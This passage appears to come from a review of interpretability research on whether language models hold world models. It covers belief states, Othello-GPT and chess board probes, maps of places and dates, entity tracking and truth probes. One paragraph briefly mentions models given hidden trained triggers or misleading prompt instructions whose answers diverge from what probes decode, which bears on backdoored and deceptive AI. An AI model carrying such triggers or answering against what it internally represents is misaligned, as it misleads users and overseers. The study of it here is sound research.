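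Their account also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when *x* is greater than one third. In that case 1 − 3*x* is negative, so a token should count for one state at one step and against it at the next, but an attention head can't give negative weights. Transformers with one head did represent the belief states incompletely and predict less well, while those with two heads succeeded by using one for positive contributions and the other for negative ones. This is stronger support than a good fit, because the account explains when the network fails and what repairs it. The formula fitted closely when the process emitted the matching token between 20% and 60% of the time, and gradually less well outside that range.

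### Richer processes and large language models

When a process has many parts, a belief state over every combination of them needs nearly as many dimensions as there are combinations. Shai and colleagues point out that for a board game, this would be more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network could use fewer dimensions by tracking each part separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studied this for parts that don't interact.

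In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the work to two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. They proved that an ideal observer who starts with independent beliefs about the agents can keep updating those beliefs separately. If each agent has three hidden states and the observer must also track which of three actions one agent takes, the beliefs need 10 dimensions instead of 26. The transformers they trained used this smaller representation, and linear probes recovered the belief state for each agent with an *R*² of at least 0.992. The result is also relevant to Othello, because when the position is certain, 64 separate records of the squares contain everything that a record of the whole board would.

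Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the belief state for one agent with the one a different sequence would have produced. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those Bayes' rule gives for the new beliefs. Partial replacements had intermediate effects. These results show that the network used the representations, although the edits did not work for every process the researchers tried.

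All these transformers had trained on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six existing language models prompts of 20,000 letters each, generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have encountered those in training. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations after that point, with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and process.

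For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained information about the belief state beyond what the next-token probabilities provide. Results were mixed for a third family, and no such extra information can exist for the fourth, Mess3. Editing the belief states in the last third of the layers shifted the models' predictions as expected, while inserting random ones did not. But a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether the rest of the belief state affected predictions of later tokens.

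Looking for belief states is harder in ordinary text, where nobody knows the true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for groups of features arranged like the points in a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalents. This arrangement can also arise without belief states, because different features cover different ranges of one variable. Prediction and intervention both supported a belief state in only one group, and the study describes its findings as preliminary.

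### Agents that pursue goals

In a separate line of theory, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of how its environment changes. This kind of world model describes the rules of change, whereas a belief state concerns the current situation.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose an agent will toss a coin ten times and must first commit to getting either at most *k* heads or more than *k*. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, a good agent will choose "more than" when *k* is 7 and "at most" when *k* is 8. The value of *k* at which it switches reveals the coin's bias. In the theorem, each toss is a visit to some state in which the agent takes a given action, and heads means that a particular state comes next.

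The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the state at every step and doesn't choose at random. For every goal made of up to *n* successive steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition with an error of at most

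√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when *n* is 51 and 0.05 when *n* is 201. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error still fell as the agents managed longer sequences of steps.

The theorem doesn't cover pure sequence predictors, which receive no goals and choose no actions. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. A next-token predictor outputs probabilities, but they are probabilities of tokens, so they don't show that it has a model of the board or the coins behind those tokens.

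A language model that carries out long tasks is closer to the kind of agent the theorem describes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough for it to hold. Because real agents are better at some tasks than others, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) seeks guarantees for one transition at a time.

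Even where the theorem applies, it concerns information that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. It would also hold for an enormous look-up table that always listed a good action. Richens and colleagues therefore do not claim that an agent uses its world model to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows.

### Where the theory stops

The argument from ideal prediction is strongest for recurrent networks, which can access the past only through their current state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) explains that transformers have no built-in pressure to compress the past into a single state, because they can look back at earlier tokens. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can predict every next token perfectly even if its final vector doesn't contain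 enough information to predict the rest of the sequence. In the repeating pattern of 0, 1 and a random bit, a transformer could produce the same final vector after "01" and "10", then tell them apart one token later by looking back. Low error therefore doesn't guarantee a belief state in any one place. This doesn't contradict Shai and colleagues, who looked for belief states across all the layers.

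Teoh and colleagues add a second training task, in which a small network must predict the transformer's next final vector from its current one and the next token. They prove that if training succeeds perfectly at both tasks, the final vector must contain everything needed to predict future tokens.

Real networks also fall short of the ideal, and often there is little to gain by reaching it. For the coins, a predictor that ignores all previous tosses has an average loss of 0.693. Using the last toss reduces this to 0.651, the last two to 0.638, and the last three to 0.633. Older tosses help very little, so there is almost no headroom, which is the gap between what simple features of the input can achieve and the best possible score. The language models that Balcells and colleagues tested typically predicted about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters, although their activations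 contained information that could have supported better predictions. Depth may also limit networks. In *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) found that the longest sequences a transformer could learn to handle depended on its number of layers.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory also doesn't predict what a network will do with sequences unlike its training data. Two networks could make the same predictions throughout training and then make different ones on such sequences.

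The theory also leaves open what the states represent. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. A computer program could produce the same heads and tails without any coins, and an ideal predictor would go through the same states. So the theory can explain why a network would keep a number that rises after heads and falls after tails, but it can't show that the number represents the probability that a particular coin is in use.

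The term "belief state" also doesn't settle whether the network believes anything. Hu and colleagues and Teoh and colleagues use it even more broadly, for any vector that contains enough information to predict the future. A spreadsheet with the update formula would also give coin A a probability of 0.74 after the first heads, but few people would say it had a belief about the coin.

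## Decoding the board from models trained on game moves

An ideal predictor of random Othello games would keep track of the position, but a real network might use shortcuts instead. Researchers have looked for a record of the board most often in Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues built in 2022.

### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Each token starts as a random vector, so the network begins with no information that C4 is next to B4 or that there is a board.

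Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on championship games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. They then checked each version's top prediction at every step of games it had not trained on. The prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the random-game version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

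Memorising games can't explain the network's low error rate. One version was trained without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree. Even if all its mistakes fell in those games, its error rate on them would be below 0.1%. Li and colleagues point out that some of those games lead to positions that other openings also reach, but the move sequences were new to the network.

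To look for the board itself, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always outputs "empty" has an error rate of 53%. They tried both linear probes and nonlinear ones, which have a layer of artificial neurons between the activations and the answer. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind reached at any layer of the model.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
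|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a baseline, because even random weights preserve some trace of the moves. Probes on it scored well above chance but still got about 26% of squares wrong. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks. Nonlinear probes did far better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so training must have added something they could decode.

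In the version trained on random games, the nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. So the network seems to build its representation of the board over several layers. Li and colleagues concluded that this representation was nonlinear "in an essential way", but that turned out to be wrong.

### Whose disc it is

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network with different labels. A disc was labelled "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right about 90.9% of squares in the earliest layer and 99.6% in the best one. With black and white as the labels, accuracy never rose above 75.0%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*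 (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found almost the same gap in an eight-layer network trained for that study, with best scores of 99.5% and 75.8%.

In the game that opens D6, E6, F6, the disc on E6 is black after the third move. It is White's turn, so the disc's relative label is "yours". If White plays C4, the disc stays black, but it is now Black's turn and the label becomes "mine". The network's record of E6 therefore reverses after every move while the disc stays black.

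To identify a disc's colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do that. Let *m* be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c*, with fixed weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. To classify both kinds of black disc correctly, *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c* must be positive. Their sum is 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. To classify both kinds of white disc correctly, *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c* must be negative. Their sum is also 2*c*, so *c* would have to be negative too, and no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

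A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts by itself, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one. The same reasoning explains the linear probes' score on colour. Empty squares are easy to identify, since a square never becomes empty again once someone plays there, and they make up about 46% of squares over a whole game. A probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73% of the time, close to the 75% the linear probes achieved.

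The relative encoding also suits the network's task, because the legal moves would be the same if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player. A network that tracks which discs belong to the player about to move can therefore use one set of rules for both sides. The encoding also helps satisfy the uniformity criterion for belief-like states, because a direction in Othello-GPT's activations always has the same meaning when read as ownership.

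Nanda and colleagues also used linear probes to read from the activations which discs had just flipped. The probes reached an F1 score of 97.1 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missed flips and false alarms.

### One code for all the squares

Linear probes treat the board as 192 separate facts, three for each of the 64 squares. They can't show whether "mine" on E6 has anything in common with "mine" on A1. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested this in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* with a probe that has to use the same code for every square.

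Their probe learns a vector **r** for each of the 64 squares and a vector **f** for each of the three labels. All the squares use the same label vectors. In one version, the square vectors have 52 numbers and the label vectors have two. The probe converts the network's activations into a table **B** with 52 rows and two columns, and scores each combination of square and label as **r**ᵀ**Bf**. To decode E6, it multiplies the table by E6's vector, which leaves two numbers, and compares those with the three label vectors.

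This probe was about 99% accurate, although it had only 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. It needed at least two numbers per label, one for a direction separating empty squares from occupied ones and another for a direction separating the player's discs from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues could reconstruct the ordinary linear probes almost perfectly from the parameters of a version with 64 numbers per square. So the 192 directions are related, and the network seems to represent ownership in much the same way across the board.

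The square vectors also formed a curved surface that showed the board's rows and columns. This is weaker evidence than the probe's accuracy, because Li and colleagues had already found a jumbled version of the board's grid when they plotted the weights of probes trained on an untrained network.

### Chess games between people

The evidence from human games was weaker at first. Even nonlinear probes misclassified 9.4% of squares in the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This might have been because strategic play makes other information more useful than an exact representation of the board, or because there were too few games to train on.

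Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected the second explanation and turned to chess, for which far more games are available. Karvonen trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer network on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, 120 times as many as in the Othello collection. The networks had to predict each character of a game in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

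A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of six piece types in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's turns and Black's, which removes the difficulty with colour. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network of the same size. At 99.6%, about one square is wrong in every four positions. This suggests that enough human games can lead a network to represent the board, though chess differs from Othello in other ways too.

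Karvonen tested the probes only on human games, which may have made the tests too easy. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks to output the full chess position. They found that scores on human games levelled off as the networks grew, while scores on games of random legal moves still differed between networks.

Karvonen also tested whether the network represented the players' skill. Chess players' skill is measured by Elo ratings, but the training text contained only moves. A linear probe on the trained network could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Leaving out everyone in between made the task easier. Still, a rough idea of a player's skill helps predict their next move, so training would reward a network for estimating it. The moves determine the position but not a player's rating,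 so the network can only estimate the rating.

### Comparing seven language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models (GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello moves. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text did not help on the random games, and with fewer games to train on, it usually made the results worse.

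Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of probing for the board. They took the final-layer activations of two models for the same games and looked for a linear transformation that would turn one set into the other. If both models represent the board, their activations should match after such a transformation. On a scale where 100% means the activations point in exactly the same direction, the pairs scored between 69% and 97%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

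That conclusion is hard to accept. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each. At that stage, the top predictions of the models trained on random games were illegal between 24% and 38% of the time, so the models did not share a reliable way to find legal moves. They might have shared a representation of how far the game had gone, or of which squares were occupied, without representing who owned each disc. A direct probe for the board is better evidence, because researchers can check its output against the true position.

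Yuan and Søgaard also found that a model's vector for one square was sometimes closest to the vector for a neighbouring square. This is consistent with the model representing a board, but players often place discs next to recent ones, so a model could also learn which squares are close together from the order of the moves.

### When the probe does the work

Researchers train probes on the correct answers, so a probe can learn to do a task that the network does not do, such as working out the board from a copy of the move list.

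*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check for this in language models. Suppose a probe seems able to tell nouns from verbs. To test it, the researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective, and train the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The network never saw these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For identifying parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones and more selective.

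*Refit the Probe* (2026) adapts the method to networks that track a changing state, such as whether a sequence has contained an even or odd number of ones. The control probes were trained on state histories from other sequences. Their accuracy on the odd-or-even task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. A probe that could predict the state from sequence position alone would have scored equally well on the real and mismatched histories.

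Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. For example, if the activations clearly identify each word, a probe can easily look up each word's random label. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) prefer to measure how briefly the correct labels can be described using the activations. This accounts for the probe's effort as well as its accuracy.

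For Othello-GPT, the untrained network serves a similar purpose to a control task. It shows that probes can't decode the board from just the move information present in any network. But training might have led the network to encode the moves more clearly, for example by recording who placed the disc on each square. A probe could get many squares right from that record even if the network hadn't computed any flips.

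### Floor and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to deal with this. Before interpreting a probe's score, researchers choose some simple facts about the input and find out how well a separate classifier can predict the answer from those alone. Its score is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the share of the headroom between them that a probe recovers is

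(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg calculated three floors without working out any flips. With only the move number and the location of the square, the classifier's accuracy on colour was 0.62. Adding information about the last four moves raised it to 0.66. Adding who had played on the square, if anyone, and how long ago raised it to 0.80. This last set of facts describes the board as if discs never flipped, so any score above 0.80 should reflect the effect of flips.

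Garg then trained new probes on Othello-GPT, using 1,000 random games. The linear colour probe's accuracy was 0.74, so its share of the headroom was

(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.06 / 0.20 = −0.30.

| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Colour, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine or theirs, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

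(The last figure comes from unrounded scores.) A negative share means that the linear colour probe's score is no evidence that the network has computed any flips, even though 74% is well above the 46% that a probe would get by always answering "empty". It doesn't mean that the network has less information than the simple facts contain, because all three probes read the same network and the third recovers nearly the whole board from it.

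The shares depend on how well researchers train their probes. Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original studies, and treats the results as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best linear colour probe had an accuracy of 79.6%. Against the same floor, that would be a share of about −2% instead of −30%, which still gives no evidence of flips. But their nonlinear probe, at 98.3%, would recover just over 90% instead of 45%. So the original claim that the board was in the activations holds up, although the original studies were wrong that its representation was nonlinear.

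The floor also depends on which simple facts the classifier uses. Garg's classifier considers little beyond each square's own history, and Garg notes that one with rough rules for guessing flips would have a higher floor. It might learn, for example, that a disc has probably flipped if the opponent has recently played on both sides of it. The linear probe's share would then fall below 92%, but probably not to zero, because the probe is right about almost 99% of squares and rough rules would probably fail when one disc had flipped several times.

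The same question applies to chess. An untrained network is a fairly weak standard for Karvonen's probes, because chess notation names the piece that moves and the square where it lands. A list of the last piece to land on each square would already give much of the board. It would go wrong where a piece had since moved away, so a floor based on that list would show whether the network keeps track of departures as well as arrivals. (Garg has also calculated floors for probes that read places and truth from language models, with mixed results.)

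### From positions to rules and use

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that decoding positions reveals little about how a network captures the rules by which positions change. They looked at three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and playing a move that is legal only for the opponent. Linear probes of Othello-GPT could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three illegal kinds from each other.

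Cao and colleagues then tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on labelled examples. They measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next and compared the shifts just before and after each move. This measure ranked a randomly chosen illegal move above a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results show that the activations distinguish legal from illegal moves, but not that the network contains anything like a written rule, since a large collection of special cases could produce the same difference.

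Control tasks and floors can't show whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Hazineh and colleagues trained single-layer networks, and even the smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from these networks, about as well as from the first layer of a deeper one. But when the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the networks' predictions did not change to match it. In the eight-layer network, the same kind of edit affected predictions when made in the middle layers but not in the last two, although the probe was just as accurate there.

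## Decoding places, dates, situations and truth from text models

A language model that processes the sentence "Alice lives in Laos" could draw on a rough position for Laos that it learned in training and that stays the same whatever the prompt. It could record that Alice lives there, which it can only get from this sentence. It could also internally mark true sentences, such as "Laos is in Asia", differently from false ones, such as "Laos is in Brazil". Researchers have looked for stored facts, described situations and marks of truth in models trained on ordinary text. Unlike Othello, ordinary text has no rulebook that fixes the right answer, so their conclusions depend heavily on what they compare the probes with.

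### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether a language model contains a literal map. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places around the world, about 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City through the Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. They also used historical figures, works of entertainment and *New York Times* headlines, which have dates instead of locations. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each name or headline and trained linear probes on it to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date.

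They scored the probes on new names using *R*², on which always guessing the average would score 0. The largest model's probes scored 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City. Nonlinear probes did little better. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

A probe could score well on a world map even if the model represented only each place's country and not its position. The probe could learn the centre of each country from its training labels and put both Paris and Marseille in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes without any places from one country, then using them to locate places there. For each place, they measured the share of other predictions that landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did. Random guessing would give an average of 0.5. With the largest model, the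 average was 0.07 when the probe had trained on other places in the country and 0.16 when it had not.

When a country was left out of their training data, the probes tended to put it in the right direction but not the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude, but say the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders. The test went better for historical figures, where leaving out a century raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

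They also intervened on a single neuron that tracked release dates in the smallest model. They held its activation at different values while the model completed prompts that named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19". This could change the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. So the model seems to use some of its information about dates, but the test covered only one neuron and three works, and no places.

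Names themselves give away a good deal. "Iowa's Dallas County", for example, contains the name of its state. Garg calculated how much by predicting locations and dates from nothing but the runs of two to four characters in each name. This gives a floor for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes:

| What the probe predicts | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
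|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Release dates | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
| Headline dates | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

For places in the world and the United States, the probes recover 63 to 77% of the headroom, so most of what spelling leaves unexplained is in the activations. The result for New York City is weaker. The floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the largest model's score and lies above the smallest model's. Gurnee and Tegmark thought the largest model's lead on this dataset hinted that big enough models could form detailed maps of cities, but that model might only be better at using borough names and numbers. Their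 own tests also suggest this, since the error was 0.43, close to random guessing, when they left out a whole borough.

Garg's shares are approximate. A better method of reading the spelling would raise the floor and lower the shares, while the assumed ceiling of 1 can only make a positive share too low. Counts of neighbouring words also contain some geography, although Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier studies of this kind covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Llama-2 may have built its map from the same sort of evidence, but it would still be a map.

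### Situations described in a text

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked in BART and T5, two early language models, for information about the situations that texts describe. This includes facts that a map of the world doesn't contain, such as where Alice lives or whether a chest is still full after someone empties it. They used two sets of texts. In the first, Alchemy, each text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The second came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventure games with objects such as keys, chests and doors.

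The models were fine-tuned to continue these texts, and linear probes were then trained to read the current state of each object. In Alchemy, the probes read a beaker's final contents from the vectors for the words that described its initial contents. This was possible because BART and T5 process the input with an encoder that has no causal mask, so the vector for an early word can include information about later events.

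The T5 probe got the complete state right for 75.5% of the beakers. Many beakers never change, so repeating their initial contents would be right 62.7% of the time, and a probe on an untrained network scored 64.9%. The T5 probe closed about 30% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. It did much better in TextWorld, where it scored 96.9%, against 81.8% for always guessing the most common state, and so closed about 83% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. It got every object in a text right for 14.3% of Alchemy texts and 53.8% of TextWorld ones.

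In Alchemy, the information about a beaker's contents was in the words describing that beaker. Probes that read the contents from another beaker's description did barely better than guessing the most common contents. The information was more spread out in TextWorld, where probes did only one to three percentage points worse when they read an object's state from mentions of a different object.

Li, Nye and Andreas then edited the representations. They wrote pairs of texts with the same initial contents, one ending with an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other the second. In the encoder's vectors for the first text, they replaced those for the description of the second beaker with vectors from the other text. The mixed vectors should represent a situation that neither text described, in which both beakers were empty. If the model used this information, it should avoid generating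 instructions to pour, drain or mix the contents of either beaker. T5 did so 75.4% of the time with the mixed vectors, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% with the unmixed vectors from the two texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

This is good evidence that the models used the information about the beakers in those vectors, but it doesn't show that they used the particular directions the probes had found, because the edit replaced whole vectors. Li, Nye and Andreas also leave open whether the models' mistakes came from errors in the represented state, which the test for misrepresentation would examine. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested state knowledge in Alchemy using a model's predictions instead of probes and got contrary results. Adding explicit state information during training improved the model considerably, so training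 on the plain text had evidently left something out.

Most current language models have no separate encoder. Because of the causal mask, they would need either to keep an up-to-date record later in the text or to work out the answer when a question arrives. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens in models including CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end with "Box 1 contains the".

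Tang and colleagues probed the activations at the final "the". In CodeLlama, probes for which box held each object were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. They also did not find updated contents in the activations for each instruction, or a sequence of earlier states in successive layers. They conclude that the models gather the relevant facts from the whole text in parallel when the question arrives, rather than updating a picture of the boxes as the text goes on.

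The models' handling of removals shows how this differs from keeping a record. Given "Remove the jar from Box 2", a model adds a tag that suppresses the word "jar" in general, instead of changing what it represents about Box 2. This should cause errors if there is another jar in Box 5. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed them in the models' behaviour, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

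So a model can often give the right answer without tracking state. This doesn't contradict Li, Nye and Andreas, who probed their encoders only after the encoders had processed the whole text. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models had little need to keep a running record because the text names every object that the answer could include. In Othello, by contrast, the move list never includes the colour of the disc on D4, so a model has to work out the flips to get it.

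Gathering facts on demand doesn't rule out belief, because people also work out many things only when asked. But if the model never works out the contents of a box that nobody asks about, those contents can't affect much else it does.

Even when nothing changes in a text, the model has to keep track of which facts go together. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to read whole statements from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama-2. Each of their texts gives the country, job and favourite food of two people. If a text says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, one probe finds the names and another finds the countries, but the method still has to work out who lives where.

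Earlier work had found that when a model reads that Alice lives in Laos and another person lives in Peru, the activations for "Alice" and "Laos" each contain a part that identifies the word and a part that links it to its partner. Swapping the linking parts makes the model treat Alice as living in Peru. To find which directions in the activations carry these links, Feng and colleagues first erased the links by moving the two people's linking parts to their midpoint. The model's average probability of a correct answer was then 0.5, the level expected from chance.

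They then considered small changes *x* to the activations for Alice and *y* to those for Laos, with opposite changes for Bob and Peru. If *F*(*x*, *y*) is the average probability of a correct answer, it should rise above 0.5 only when *x* and *y* are directions that the model uses to link a person with a country. The second derivative

*H* = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F*(*x*, *y*)

shows how the effect of changing one depends on changing the other. Feng and colleagues used *H* to measure how strongly any two activations are linked, and matched each country with the name to which it had the strongest link.

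The probes were trained on simple template sentences, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The overlap between the decoded statements and the correct ones was within 10% of the overlap achieved by asking the model directly. Three further tests made the model's answers unreliable by using misleading instructions in the prompt, hidden triggers trained into the model, or the model's gender bias. In these tests, the decoded statements matched the text better than the model's answers did.

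The accuracy alone isn't strong evidence of a world model, because the text states all the facts. In the template sentences, a program could match each country to the name just before it. *How High Is 0.6?* found a similar problem with probes from 2024 that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations with Llama-2-Chat. The best probes were 94 to 98% accurate, but a classifier using only the conversations' wording scored 92 to 98%. Language models, including Llama-2-Chat, had written the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the result neither supports nor rules out an internal model of the user.

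The gap between the decoded statements and the model's answers resembles that of a person who believes one thing and says another. But Feng and colleagues decoded a record of what the text says, and a model would need the same record to continue a novel about Alice. It might also need to track what Alice believes, which could differ from both what is true in the story and what is true in the real world.

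### Marks of truth

Truth probes test whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones, a distinction that a record of a story lacks. Some sceptics argue that a system trained only to predict text has no reason to track the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and tracking the truth helped them do that. It might also help a system predict text.

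Researchers have tried several ways to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell gave models simple true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals, and trained a small nonlinear network to classify the statements from the models' activations. The same year, Marks and Tegmark looked for a single direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Their simplest method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

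Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that doesn't need anyone to label the statements. It uses pairs of contradictory statements, and looks for a probe that gives one a high probability and the other a low one. If the probabilities are *p* and *q*, training minimises

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that gives both statements a probability of 0.5. The weakness of this method is that the statements also differ in properties other than truth, so the probe might instead find, for example, which one most people would agree with.

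In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann tested methods for decoding truth, some trained with labels and some without, on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, roughly chance. A person who believes that Paris is in France will reject "Paris is not in France", so an internal signal that fails on negation can't represent what the model takes to be true.

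But the failure may have come from the probe's training. Suppose the model represents whether a city and a country go together. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" could learn to detect this association instead of truth. It would then be wrong about "Paris is not in France". If the training data include equal numbers of plain and negated sentences, the association no longer predicts truth, because a matching city and country make a plain sentence true and a negated one false. A linear probe can't combine the association with the presence of "not", for the same reason that it can't work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. It can succeed only if the network has already combined them.

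The results from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, which Garg compared with floors based on wording, fit this explanation:

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Floor from wording | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentences about cities | Negated sentences about cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Plain and negated sentences about cities | Negated Spanish–English translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
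| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

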